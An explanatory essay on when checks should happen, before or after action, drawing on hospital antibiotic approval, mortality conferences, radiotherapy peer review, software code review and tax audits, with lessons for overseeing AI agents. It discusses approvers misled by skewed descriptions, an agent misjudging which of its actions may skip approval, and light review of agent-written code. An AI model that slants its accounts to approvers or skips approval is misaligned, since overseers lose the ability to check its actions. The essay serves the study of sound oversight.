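When a hospital restricts one antibiotic, doctors may switch to another, which can be worse. Barlam and colleagues describe a hospital that required approval for cephalosporins, a group of antibiotics. One kind of resistant infection became less common, but doctors used more imipenem, another antibiotic, and imipenem-resistant *Pseudomonas* infections rose by 69%. An organisation that restricts one of an AI agent's tools should likewise check which tools the agent uses instead.

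A doctor can also describe her patient in a way that makes approval more likely. Approvers give worse advice when they rely on an inaccurate description, so Barlam and colleagues recommend that approvers read the patient's records themselves. Anthropic hides its coding agent's explanations from the automatic approver for a similar reason.

Even when approvers have accurate information, the result depends on their skill. At one hospital, a pharmacist and a senior infectious-disease doctor gave appropriate advice 87% of the time, compared with 47% for the trainee specialists who covered nights and weekends. Treatment failed for 15% of patients when the pharmacist and senior doctor advised, and for 28% when the trainees did.

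### What hospitals do now

Few American children's hospitals rely mainly on approval. *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs* (Manice, Plattner and colleagues, 2025) surveyed their stewardship programmes in 2023. Of the 60 programmes that described their main method, 53% named later review, 42% a mixture and 5% approval. In *Antimicrobial stewardship programs in a network of Canadian acute care hospitals*, about 90% of the hospitals with a programme used later review and 37% used approval.

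But 79% of the children's programmes required approval for at least some drugs. Among those that restricted any cephalosporins, 95% required approval for the newest combinations, but only 23% required it for cefepime, an older cephalosporin. Most reviewed the use of both.

Of the programmes that used approval, 61% let doctors start a restricted drug overnight and ask later for permission to continue it. This gets the drug to patients with dangerous infections immediately and limits unnecessary treatment to a few doses.

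A hospital can go further and make every approval expire. The study of re-authorization compared a single approval at the start with one that doctors had to renew on day 3. Under ordinary review, the patient stays on the drug if a busy doctor ignores the advice. If the approval expires, she has to justify continuing the drug, when the culture results are usually available. But if she forgets to renew it, a patient who still needs the drug could miss a dose, so the hospital has to remind her before the approval expires.

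## Medical case review: mortality conferences and sampled charts

When a stewardship team reviews an antibiotic on day 3, the doctor can still change the rest of the treatment. Hospitals also review cases after the patient has gone home or died, when the review can only help later patients. Suppose a review improves a surgeon's work enough to help 3% of patients with a certain condition. If she later treats 1,000 of them, about 30 will benefit, but if the condition is rare and she treats only ten, probably none will.

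### Codman's end-result idea

The Boston surgeon Ernest Codman spent much of his career arguing for this kind of review. Donabedian (1989), in *The End Results of Health Care*, quotes his view that "every hospital should follow every patient it treats" long enough to learn whether the treatment worked, and ask why if it didn't.

Each patient would have a card listing the symptoms, the diagnosis, the treatment plan, any complications and the result each year afterwards. A committee of trustees, administrators and doctors would search the cards for the cause of each failure. Codman's list of causes included poor surgical judgement, lack of equipment, patients who couldn't cooperate and incurable diseases. A bad result was therefore only a reason to look at the care, which might turn out to have been good.

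He applied the method to himself, accounting for each of the 141 deaths among his patients in 15 years at the Massachusetts General Hospital. In 1914 he resigned in protest at its system of promotion by seniority, then asked to come back as chief surgeon because his results were better than his colleagues'. The following year he unveiled a cartoon that mocked Boston's doctors for profiting from unnecessary operations. He lost friends, his teaching post at Harvard and part of his income as a result.

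Codman wanted hospitals to follow every patient, but he accepted that a hospital that couldn't do so could learn a lot from deaths alone. Most hospitals now come closer to reviewing only deaths than to following every patient.

### Cases that ended badly

In a *morbidity and mortality conference*, doctors meet to discuss patients who died or had complications. American training programmes for doctors have had to hold them since 1983, according to *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*.

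*Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences* (François, Prate and colleagues, 2016) studied 59 of these conferences at three French university hospitals. The typical conference met four times a year and covered 18 cases. Of the 766 cases recorded, 352 were deaths, 405 were complications and only nine were near misses, in which something went wrong but the patient was not harmed.

Choosing cases by outcome finds more mistakes per case than choosing at random, but it misses most of them. Suppose surgeons make a mistake in 100 of 1,000 operations. Complications follow 10% of the operations with a mistake and 4% of the others, so there are 46 complications, ten of them after a mistake. Surgeons who review all 46 at a conference could find ten mistakes, while a random 46 operations would include about five. But they would miss the other 90 mistakes, which did no harm this time. They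 also couldn't use these cases to estimate how often surgeons make mistakes, because 22% of the cases include a mistake, compared with 10% of all operations.

Nearly all the French conferences discussed clinical practice, and about half discussed communication or organisation. Most looked for failures in the patient's care, but only 25 of the 59 analysed the underlying causes thoroughly, and just three used a structured method to do so.

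### Whether practice changes

The French conferences agreed on 282 improvements, although 17 of the 59 conferences produced none. Hospitals carried out 76% of the improvements at least partly within a year, but checked the effect of only 26%. Only eight conferences reviewed their earlier decisions at every meeting.

About a quarter of the improvements were new or revised checklists, protocols or policies. *Investigators are human too*, an article on investigations of patient safety incidents, counts rewritten policies, reminders and retraining as weak remedies. These remedies rely on staff changing their behaviour and leave faults such as badly designed equipment in place.

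Conferences that kept a record of their decisions scored much higher on the researchers' index of effectiveness. But the index partly counts improvements, and a written record makes them easier to count, so some of the difference may come from better record-keeping rather than greater effectiveness.

There is little evidence that mortality conferences benefit patients. François and colleagues cite a few single-hospital studies that found fewer cardiac arrests or fewer cases of pneumonia in patients on ventilators, and others that found no improvement. De Vos, Verhagen and Hamming (2023), in *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, conclude that there is no definitive evidence that the conferences work. Complication rates depend on many other things, so it's hard to isolate the effect of the conferences.

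### Looking for harm in a random sample

A hospital that wants to know how often it harms patients has to include those who seemed to do well. The Global Trigger Tool, from the American non-profit Institute for Healthcare Improvement, does this with a small random sample. Griffin and Resar (2009), in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, set out the method:

1. Every two weeks, the hospital picks ten random records of adult patients who left, or died, more than 30 days earlier. The gap allows time for any readmission to show up.
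2. Two reviewers, usually nurses or pharmacists, separately search each record for *triggers*, which are signs that something may have gone wrong.
3. When they find a trigger, they read the relevant part of the record to see whether medical care harmed the patient.
4. The reviewers compare their findings and agree on a list of *adverse events*, the tool's term for such harm, and how severe each one was.
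5. A doctor questions them about the list and makes the final decision, usually without reading the records.

One trigger is a dose of vitamin K, which doctors use to reverse the effect of some blood-thinning drugs. A reviewer who finds one in a chart looks for signs that the patient bled. If there are any, the reviewer counts the bleeding as an adverse event, and otherwise moves on.

Reviewers spend no more than 20 minutes on a record, however long it is. Before this rule, they tended to choose short, easy records, which made the sample less random. With the limit, they will miss some harm in long records, but the work takes the two of them only about 13 hours a month, plus meetings.

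The tool counts harm from treatment, whether or not anyone made a mistake. It counts a stroke caused by a blood-thinning drug, but not a stroke in a patient whose doctor failed to treat his high blood pressure.

Ten records are too few to estimate the rate of harm in a single fortnight. If a third of patients suffer harm, the sample will usually contain from one to six harmed patients, so hospitals plot the results over many months and look for a trend.

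### Ten times as many adverse events

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared the tool with two common alternatives, voluntary reporting by staff and Patient Safety Indicators, which a computer calculates from the diagnosis codes in a hospital's records. They applied all three methods to the same 795 randomly chosen patients at three large American hospitals. At one hospital, a separate team also read everything available about each patient, which gave the researchers a standard to measure the methods against.

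| Method | Adverse events found at three hospitals | Share of harmed patients identified at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 94.9% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 5.8% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0% |

A third of the patients had suffered harm. Although these hospitals had well-established safety programmes, their staff reported only four of the 393 events. An organisation that relies on people to report an AI agent's mistakes could underestimate how often they happen just as badly.

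But "ten times" refers to harm, not mistakes. More than half of the events caused temporary harm that didn't lengthen the patient's stay, and the researchers didn't try to judge which events were preventable. The tool was also less impressive on the worst cases. It found four of the eight events that ended in death, and the computer codes found the other four. The institute that developed the tool paid for part of the study, and all the researchers had ties to it.

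Reviewers using the tool agree fairly well. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a systematic review that found agreement of 83% to 94% and an average *kappa* of 0.65. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two reviewers each find harm in a third of records, they will agree on 56% of records by chance. Agreement of 85% is then about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect, a kappa of 0.66.

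Agreement between reviewers can be much worse. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, which used a different search method, one team repeated its review a year later and got largely the same results (0.74), but two different teams hardly agreed with each other (0.24). A hospital that changes its reviewers may therefore see its measured harm rate change even if its care stays the same. Preventability is even harder to judge. In a Dutch study, *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, reviewers agreed on whether harm had occurred but not on whether it was preventable.

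### Telling doctors how they did

Hospitals also audit records to see how often a doctor follows a particular standard, then show her the result. *Audit and feedback*, the latest review of this method by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 292 randomised trials up to June 2020.

The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, equivalent to doctors giving the recommended treatment to 62.7% of patients instead of 60%. The middle half of the results ranged from no improvement to 8.6 points, so practice stayed the same or got worse in at least a quarter of them. When the reviewers gave more weight to larger trials, the average improvement was 6.2 points. Many trials combined feedback with training or reminders, which may explain some of the improvement.

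*No more 'business as usual' with audit and feedback interventions* reports that an earlier edition covered 140 trials and found a median of 4.3 points. The method looks less effective now that there is more evidence.

Feedback worked better when doctors had a lot of room to improve, and when it covered a doctor's own patients instead of her whole team's. It also helped to compare her with the best performers, to involve a respected colleague she knew, and to give her a specific plan. Repeated feedback had smaller effects, which the reviewers hadn't expected.

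The same audit finding could lead to much more improvement in AI agents than in a hospital, because one fix can correct every copy of an agent, while a hospital has to persuade each doctor separately.

### Judging care by how it turned out

Reviewers who know that a patient did badly tend to think worse of the care. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) measured this *outcome bias* in 112 practising anaesthesiologists. They took 21 cases in which a patient had suffered a temporary or permanent injury under anaesthetic, and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the versions randomly into two sets and asked the doctors, who didn't know the purpose of the study, to rate the care.

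Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

A reviewer could justify treating a bad outcome as evidence of a mistake that the record doesn't mention. In the surgical example above, mistakes were twice as common among operations with complications as among operations in general. But Baron and Hershey (1988) found the same bias even when people understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. Those who were asked said they shouldn't consider the outcome, but they still did.

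The bias also affects training. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 Dutch supervisors marked trainee doctors' diagnostic decisions out of ten, with five or below meaning inadequate. They gave an average of 6.26 when the last sentence of the case described a good outcome and 5.25 when it described a bad one.

Mortality conferences are especially prone to outcome bias because everyone knows why the case is on the agenda. In the surgical example, 36 of the 46 complications followed operations without a mistake. If knowing the outcome shifts opinion by 31 percentage points, as in Caplan and colleagues' study, the surgeons will wrongly withhold an "appropriate" rating from about 11 of those 36, which is about as many as the 10 operations that did involve a mistake.

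The most direct remedy is to hide the outcome from the reviewers. A commentary on AHRQ PSNet, the American health-quality agency's patient-safety website, recommends doing this and having an independent panel assess the care in a structured way. Someone has to end each record at the decision under review. The hospital also has to mix in cases that went well, or the reviewers will guess that every case ended badly.

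Another remedy is to discuss good outcomes openly. At Leiden University Medical Center, de Vos and colleagues' own hospital, surgical teams review every patient discharged the previous week, not just those with complications. In the same meeting, they discuss every patient due for admission the following week to look for problems in the planned cases.

Hiding the outcome from auditors would be easier with AI agents, because software can show the plan and the information the agent had while withholding the result. But the result can reveal a fault that isn't visible in the plan. An organisation can get both benefits by having the auditor record a judgement of the plan before seeing the result.

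### Radiotherapy plans before and after the first session

Radiotherapy is one of the few treatments with a detailed written plan that colleagues can check before or during treatment. The oncologist outlines the tumour and nearby organs on a scan and chooses a dose, which the patient often receives over several sessions. In *peer review*, other specialists check these decisions.

North American radiation oncologists mostly review cases after treatment has started, according to *Chasing Zero Harm in Radiation Oncology*. Even in Canada, where guidance emphasises review before the first session, this happens in fewer than 40% of cases.

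*Evaluating Peer Review of Palliative Radiation Plans* (Gulstene, Mutsaers and colleagues, 2024) gives the best comparison of reviewing plans before and after they start. At a cancer centre in Ontario, oncologists' colleagues reviewed 1,942 plans for radiation to relieve symptoms, 47% of them before treatment began and 43% during it. The reviewers recommended changes to 1.2% of the plans, and oncologists changed 0.9%. Adjusted for other factors, the odds of a change were about 4.6 times as high when the review came before treatment. One of the paper's tables reverses this comparison, but the abstract and the discussion of the results agree that early review led to more changes.

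With only 18 changed plans, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 14. The timing of the reviews wasn't randomized, so the plans colleagues reviewed early may have differed from the rest. But the result is plausible, because changing a plan midway means allowing for the radiation the patient has already had, so a reviewer may let a small fault pass. Even the early review wasn't a true approval step, because the treating oncologist could ignore the advice.

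Other centres change far more plans. Gulstene and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 11,491 mostly curative plans, in which peer review changed 10.8%, with individual studies ranging from 3% to 100%. *Does a peer review group consensus process for MR-Linac patients affect clinical care?* reports that review before treatment on an MRI-guided machine changed 20 of 55 plans. These figures can't show the effect of timing, because the centres treated different patients and defined a change differently. The choice of reviewer may matter as much as timing. *Radiologist Involvement in Radiation Oncology Peer Review* found that plans changed in 49% of cases when a radiologist took part and in 25% when none did.

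At the Ontario centre, team review took 36 minutes of staff time per plan and led to one change for every 97 plans, or about 58 hours of work per change. When a single oncologist reviewed each plan instead, total staff time was about the same, but doctors' time fell from 21 minutes to 10.

If colleagues find a mistake after five of 20 sessions, they can still correct the other 15. But a third of the Ontario plans delivered a standard dose in five sessions, and the team met weekly, so a patient who began such a course the day after a meeting could have had four sessions by the next one. Of the 82 plans that colleagues reviewed only after treatment had finished, 54 were for a single session. A centre without enough reviewers to check every plan in advance should check those for the shortest courses first.

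## Software projects: review before or after a change is merged

Unlike a dose of radiation, a bad change to a program can usually be undone within minutes. Software projects have therefore been able to try reviewing changes both before and after adding them to the shared code, a step programmers call *merging* or *committing*.

### Apache's two policies

The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports free software projects, defines both policies in its *ASF Glossary*. Under *review-then-commit*, a change needs at least three votes in favour and no veto before anyone adds it to the shared code. Under *commit-then-review*, a trusted developer adds the change immediately, and others can object afterwards.

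Under commit-then-review, a single veto forces the project to revert a merged change. The objector has to give a valid technical reason, but nobody can outvote her, and the veto stands until she withdraws it. Few auditors have that much power. Apache still warns that commit-then-review may let more bugs through, because nobody has to review a change.

The web server's developers adopted commit-then-review in 1998. *Commit-then-Review 1998*, a slide by Roy Fielding, one of the server's founders, lists the problems they wanted to solve, such as reviews that arrived when the author wasn't working on the project. A volunteer who finished a repair on Sunday evening might get her third vote on Wednesday, when she was busy with her job. They decided to commit changes first when agreement was likely and review them afterwards from the log.

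According to InfoQ's *A case study of Apache peer/code review processes* (2007), companies have tended to prefer to review changes before merging them, because they would rather lose a change than let a bad one in. Apache projects also use a compromise called *lazy consensus*, in which a developer announces a change and, if nobody objects within, say, three days, treats the silence as approval and goes ahead.

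### What a project can and can't take back

Under version control, a developer can *revert* a bad change by adding a new one that cancels it. *Lazy Consensus*, a guide for the Apache Airavata project, calls the version control system a "time machine" and lets developers who are prepared to undo their work act without asking first. It also tells them to commit early and often. A small recent change is easier to remove than a large one that other people have built on.

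But a revert restores only the code. If an update to the kettle shop's website deletes every customer's phone number, reverting it brings back the box for typing a number, but the shop has to recover the numbers from a backup. If a programmer accidentally publishes a password, a revert leaves it in the project's history and in any copies people have made, so the shop has to replace the password and find out whether anyone used it. Once customers have installed a faulty release, its developers can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

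Even in Apache projects where developers commit changes before review, the project's management committee votes on a release before publishing it. The Apache Software Foundation's *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* also separates important, hard-to-reverse decisions from everyday ones.

### Ten years of Apache reviews

*Open source software peer review practices* (Rigby, German and Storey, 2008) compared the two policies at the Apache server project, using archived email and version control records. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) analysed Apache again and added five other large projects.

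Between 1996 and 2005, Apache's developers posted about 4,600 changes to the mailing list for review and made about 32,000 commits. Even if every posted change had been committed as a single commit, posted changes would make up only 14% of commits, so most changes were probably committed without prior review on the list.

The table shows the range of medians across the projects that used each policy.

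| | Review first | Commit first |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first reply | 2.3 to 6.5 hours | 1.9 to 4.0 hours |
| Length of the whole discussion | 23 to 46 hours | 5.6 to 19.4 hours |
| Author's time with the project | 275 to 564 days | 558 to 1,269 days |

Developers who committed changes before review were more experienced because projects give that permission only to developers they trust. At Apache, review discussions after a commit were 37% shorter than those before one, and reviewers raised about a quarter fewer issues. These figures account for the size of the change, the number of reviewers, and the experience of both developers and reviewers.

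Later reviewers may have raised fewer issues without missing more faults. Trusted developers may have written better code in ways that the measures of experience didn't capture, or reviewers may not have raised minor points after a change was merged. The count of issues also included questions and false alarms. Nobody knows how many faults the changes contained, so the study can't show what share of them either policy caught.

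Reviewers replied to only 8% of Apache's commits. Developers in these projects comment only when they have something to add, so a reply usually meant someone had spotted a possible problem. No reply could mean several people had read the change and liked it, or that nobody had looked. One Apache developer feared the policy would become "commit-then-whatever". Rigby and colleagues found the number of reviews rose and fell with the number of commits (a correlation of 0.80), which suggests that reviewers kept up. But the most active 5% or so of reviewers took part in 72% of the discussions, so the project could have lost much of its auditing if a few people had left.

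When developers ask for review first, a change that gets no reply stays out of the code. About a quarter of the changes posted for review at Apache got no reply, as did two-thirds of those at FreeBSD, an operating system. Reviewers rarely returned to a change they had ignored for a week. A shortage of reviewers therefore keeps good changes out of the code under this policy, whereas it leaves bad changes in when review happens after merging.

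Review after a commit was also fast compared with the pace of work. Apache's developers made about nine commits a day, so only one or two other changes would have followed a faulty one within four hours. If AI agents made 1,000 changes a day, about 170 would follow in the same time. Only 2% to 3% of the issues reviewers raised after a commit came up more than a week later, not counting bugs that users reported elsewhere.

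### LLVM's conditions for committing first

In a survey of practitioners, *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) found strong opposition to abandoning code review, but respondents thought that committing first could be acceptable under some conditions. LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, has put such conditions in writing. (A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that a computer can run.)

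LLVM's review policy lets a developer commit a change before review if it is small or she owns that part of the code, provided the community would probably agree with it. Significant changes and any she is unsure about need review first. Once she has asked for review, she can't treat silence as approval.

After a commit, the author has to respond promptly to comments, or others may revert the change. Anyone with a concern that would have blocked the change before the commit can ask her to revert it, and she is expected to do so before they argue about it. The change may later go back in almost unchanged. LLVM tells its developers that a revert is normal and doesn't mean they did anything wrong. This makes the audit faster, because an author who felt accused would probably defend her change while everyone else worked around it.

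The exemption for small changes depends on authors recognising which ones are harmless. LLVM's developers label changes that shouldn't affect what the software does, such as tidying up the code. In a discussion titled *RFC: Require Pull Requests for all llvm-project commits*, one maintainer reported that 7% of the changes reverted over the previous year had this label. He estimated that about 2% of all changes with the label did alter the software's behaviour. An AI agent that decides which of its own actions are routine enough to skip approval will make the same kind of mistake.

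That discussion concerned a plan to require a pull request for every change, even if nobody had to approve it. One developer hoped this would help people coordinate reviews after a commit. At the time, reviewers couldn't see what others had already read, so they repeated each other's work, if they reviewed anything at all. A pull request also notifies the people who maintain the affected code.

Opponents replied that experienced reviewers were already scarce. One of them warned against also requiring tests to pass before every merge. If a bad change broke the shared code, the developer removing it would have to wait for the tests while everyone else worked with the broken version. A company that requires approval for an AI agent's plans should likewise let staff stop the agent or undo its work without asking first.

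LLVM went ahead with the plan to require pull requests, but does not require that they be approved. In *RFC: Removing the "Require Pull Request" bypass*, Petr Hosek announced a one-day trial for 3 March 2026 and set 31 March as the date for making the rule permanent. According to *Require Pull Requests for all CIRCT commits*, CIRCT, a related project for designing computer chips, also adopted the rule and requires neither approval nor passing tests.

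### Approval from outside the team

In many large companies, a manager or a committee called a change advisory board must approve each change before it reaches customers. DORA, a Google research programme that surveys people who work in software, has found that this slows teams down. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports no evidence that more formal outside review goes with a lower *change fail rate*, the share of changes to live systems that cause a failure. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

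Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes a stronger conclusion from a book on the research, that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". A survey that only compares companies can't show this, because companies with riskier systems may be more likely to set up a board, and some may set one up because their changes keep failing. Suppose a bank has a board for its old payment system, and 15% of changes fail, but 20% would fail without the board. Another company runs a simple website without a board, and 15% of its changes also fail. A survey would find the same failure rate at both companies, even though the board prevents a quarter of the bank's failures.

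Another problem with the 2.6 figure is that DORA measures performance partly by how often a team releases changes and how long each one takes to reach customers. A board that delays every change therefore lowers a team's score on those measures, even if it also prevents expensive failures.

DORA's explanation for the lack of benefit is still plausible. Slow approval encourages teams to save up changes and release them together. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, and 2% of them contain a fault. If it releases them one at a time, about two releases fail, and the team knows which change to remove each time. If it releases them in four batches of 25, each batch has a 40% chance of containing a fault. When a batch fails, the team has to search 25 changes for the cause, and withdrawing the batch also removes the good changes. The board is worth having only if it catches enough faults to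 outweigh these problems.

The research doesn't support merging without any review. DORA's summary of its 2019 report recommends replacing heavyweight approval with automatic checks and review by colleagues during development. In most teams, that means another programmer reads the change before it is merged.

### Tests, gradual release and rollback

Several engineering practices reduce the harm a bad change can do before someone finds it. The first is automated testing, which can check a change even when no person reads it before it is merged. Programs run the new code and compare its results with the expected ones. Under LLVM's developer policy, every new feature or fix should come with a test, and each pull request should pass a set of checks before it is merged. Further tests run on groups of changes after they are merged, because running them on every change would take too many resources.

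If a test fails after a commit and the author can't quickly fix the problem, LLVM's policy is to revert the change immediately. The project calls this "revert to green", after the colour that shows the tests are passing. The author can then look for the cause while everyone else keeps working.

A company that runs a website can also release a new version to a few customers first. Suppose the kettle shop gets 500 orders an hour, and a new version of its website charges every customer twice for delivery. One overcharged customer in 100 complains, and the shop takes two hours after the first complaint to withdraw the new version.

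| Share of customers who get the new version | Overcharged before the first complaint | Overcharged in the next two hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 110 |

The gradual release prevents 90% of the harm, but only harm that would come after the first complaint. On average, 100 customers are still overcharged before one complains, which takes 20 hours at 1% of orders instead of 12 minutes at full release. If the shop expanded the release after a morning without complaints, it would lose most of the benefit. A program that compared each charge with the price list would work better, because it could catch the fault on the first order.

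A small trial can also miss rare faults. By the rule of three, the shop could process 1,000 orders without a problem and still release a version that overcharges 12 customers a day.

Programmers can also put new code behind a *feature switch*, a setting that turns the code on or off without a new release. They can then merge the code with the switch off, and a reviewer can read it any time before someone turns it on. If the feature causes trouble, the shop turns it off again. Without a switch, the shop can *roll back* the website to the previous version, which takes longer and removes any other changes released at the same time.

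Review can't recover deleted data, whether it happens before or after a merge, but programmers can often postpone the deletion. For example, a shop moving customers' phone numbers to a new database can copy them, use both databases for a month, and delete the old one only after checking that nothing is missing from the new one. The shop can then review most of the work after merging it and require approval before the deletion.

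### OpenAI's case for merging quickly

These practices matter more when AI agents write more code than people can read. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a product without writing any code by hand. The company's coding agent, Codex, wrote about a million lines in five months. Three engineers, and later seven, directed the work and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product, and some outsiders have tested it.

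Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until the reviewing agents are satisfied. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and few checks can block a merge. If a test fails unpredictably, the team often runs it again later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo explains that when agents produce far more than people have time to check, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that working this way would be irresponsible for a team with a low output.

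The volume of code supports his point about attention. A million lines in 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, while the typical change in the open-source projects that Rigby and colleagues studied was between 11 and 35 lines. In *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, respondents' median answer for the largest acceptable review was 800 lines. Each OpenAI engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day, so reviewing them all would mean reading more than 2,300 lines every day.

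Whether it costs less to fix faulty changes after they are merged than to review every change first depends on how much harm they do. Suppose a review takes $50 of an engineer's time and the delay costs another $50. If 5% of changes are faulty and the reviewer catches 60% of those, reviewing before the merge saves money only when a faulty change does more than $3,333 of harm. A broken page in an internal product does much less, since a colleague will report it and an agent can repair it the same day. A change that exposes customers' data could do far more, and users might not notice it.

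OpenAI's team still did some checking in advance. It wrote strict rules about which parts of the product's code may depend on which others, and programs enforce these rules on every change.

Faults also take more work to correct the longer they remain. Codex copies patterns in the existing code, including bad ones, so one poor solution can spread to many later changes. The engineers used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up. They then wrote down the principles they wanted the code to follow and had agents search for violations regularly. The agents propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. This audit covers the whole program, so it can find faults that no one noticed when the change was merged.

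Lopopolo doesn't report how many of the 1,500 changes caused faults or how many the team later reversed, so we can't tell from his account whether light checking saved work overall. He also says the team doesn't yet know whether code written this way will stay coherent over several years. The team itself estimated that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, and that estimate covers only building the product.

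### LLVM's stricter rule for AI-written code

LLVM still lets trusted developers commit small changes before review, but it has moved toward earlier checks for AI-written changes. Its policy on AI tools requires contributors to read and review everything a language model has written for them before asking anyone else to look at it. They must also label changes with substantial AI-written content and be able to answer questions about them. The policy bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, including automated reviewers that post comments nobody has checked.

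The project adopted the rule after an increase in low-value AI-assisted contributions during 2025, according to LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. The rule is mainly meant to protect reviewers' time, so it is not evidence that AI-written code contains more faults. Suppose a contributor can produce a change with an AI tool in two minutes, and a reviewer needs 30 minutes to assess it. A hundred such changes would take contributors a little over three hours and reviewers 50 hours. If contributors have to read their changes first, they do more of the checking themselves and have a reason not to submit poor ones.

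A contributor might still skim the code and say that she has read it. Requiring her to answer questions about it lets reviewers check. A company could likewise ask the people who approve an agent's plans to explain a few of them.

The two policies differ partly because of who has to deal with mistakes. OpenAI's engineers chose to merge quickly, and they and their colleagues deal with most of the faults. At LLVM, a stranger can send in a change with almost no effort, but the project's maintainers have to review it, and several large companies build their own software with LLVM. LLVM has made one exception to its rule, for a bot that uses language models to help maintain one set of build files, and will consider others case by case.

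## Tax enforcement: random audits as a deterrent

Tax authorities accept most returns without examining them. Most people pay the amount they report owing, knowing that an auditor might check their figures later. The authority recovers some money from the few people it audits. It may gain much more from everyone else if they pay the right amount because they might be audited.

### The inspection game

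Game theorists study this problem with the *inspection game*, a model they also apply to fare dodging, pollution and arms control. In the simplest version, a taxpayer owes *T* and can either pay it or declare nothing. The authority can choose to audit her at a cost of *c*. If she has evaded the tax, an audit always reveals it, and she has to pay the tax plus a fine, *F*.

| | The authority audits | The authority doesn't audit |
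|---|---|---|
| The taxpayer pays | She pays T, and the authority keeps T − c | She pays T, and the authority keeps T |
| The taxpayer evades | She pays T + F, and the authority keeps T + F − c | She pays nothing, and the authority gets nothing |

Suppose the tax and the fine are $1,000 each, and an audit costs $100. If the authority never audited, every taxpayer would evade. The authority would then audit them all, because each $100 audit would bring in $2,000 in tax and fines. Everyone would then pay, so the authority would find nothing and stop auditing. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, because the other's response would give it a reason to change.

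The game settles only if both sides are unpredictable, and each acts at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. If the authority audits a share *a* of taxpayers, evading costs a(T + F) on average, while paying costs T. These are equal when:

Audit rate = T / (T + F)

If a share *q* of taxpayers evade, an audit brings in an average of q(T + F) and costs *c*. These are equal when:

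Evasion rate = c / (T + F)

In the example, the authority audits 50% of taxpayers and 5% of them evade.

The audit rate doesn't depend on what an audit costs. If the cost doubles to $200, the authority still audits half of the taxpayers, but evasion doubles to 10%, because it takes more evaders to make an audit worthwhile. Raising the fine from $1,000 to $3,000 halves evasion to 2.5%, but also halves the audit rate to 25%.

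### Committing to an audit rate

The authority can do better by announcing an audit rate in advance and keeping to it. If it audits slightly more than 50% of taxpayers, paying is cheaper than evading, and evasion stops. The authority then collects $1,000 from each taxpayer and spends about $50 on audits, which leaves about $950.

The tax agency also keeps $950 per taxpayer without committing to an audit rate, because fines from the evaders it catches make up for the tax it loses from those it misses. In this example, committing to a rate ends evasion but raises no extra money. Preventing violations matters more to an organisation that checks an AI agent's plans, because a fine can replace missing tax but can't restore a deleted file.

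The authority may find it hard to keep its promise. Once everyone pays, each audit costs $100 and finds nothing, so an authority that is short of money will want to skip some. If taxpayers notice, evasion becomes worthwhile again. The employer in Strausz's model had the same temptation to skip checking a job that had gone well.

### Why people pay when audits are rare

Real audit rates are far below 50%. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) closed 497,621 audits in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Compliance presence*. It processed almost 162.8 million individual tax returns, according to *IRS highlights achievements in 2025 Data Book report* (2026), by the Wisconsin accountants' association WICPA. Even if every audit had been of an individual, the IRS would have audited only about one return in 330. In the inspection game, an audit rate that low would deter someone from evading $1,000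 of tax only if the fine were more than about $326,000.

The IRS audits people with very high incomes more often, but still too rarely for the simple game to explain why they pay. The table shows audit rates for 2021 returns, the most recent ones that the IRS can normally no longer reopen.

| Income reported | Share audited | Fine needed to deter someone from evading $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $5 million | 0.9% | $110,000 |
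| $5 million to $10 million | 3.9% | $24,600 |
| $10 million or more | 6.6% | $14,200 |

Most people pay partly because the tax authority already knows much of what they earn. American employers and other payers report wages and many other kinds of income to the IRS, and its software compares these reports with tax returns. The IRS closed 987,460 cases of mismatched income in 2025, about twice the number of audits, and assessed $5.9 billion in additional tax. In a separate programme, it used the same reports to find people who hadn't filed a return. For a worker who leaves her wages off her return, the chance of being caught is therefore much higher than the audit rate.

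This matching is an automated audit after the fact. The IRS also looks for arithmetic and clerical errors before it pays a refund, and it lets some large companies settle tax questions with it before they file.

### Audits and warning letters in Denmark

A Danish experiment separated the effect of audits from the effect of these outside reports. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, selected a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Auditors thoroughly examined the returns of a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, randomly chosen people in both groups received letters threatening either a certain audit or a 50% chance of one.

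The audits found almost no evasion of tax on income that employers, banks or other third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Both an earlier audit and a threatening letter led people to declare more of this self-reported income. Neither affected third-party-reported income, because there was very little evasion to deter.

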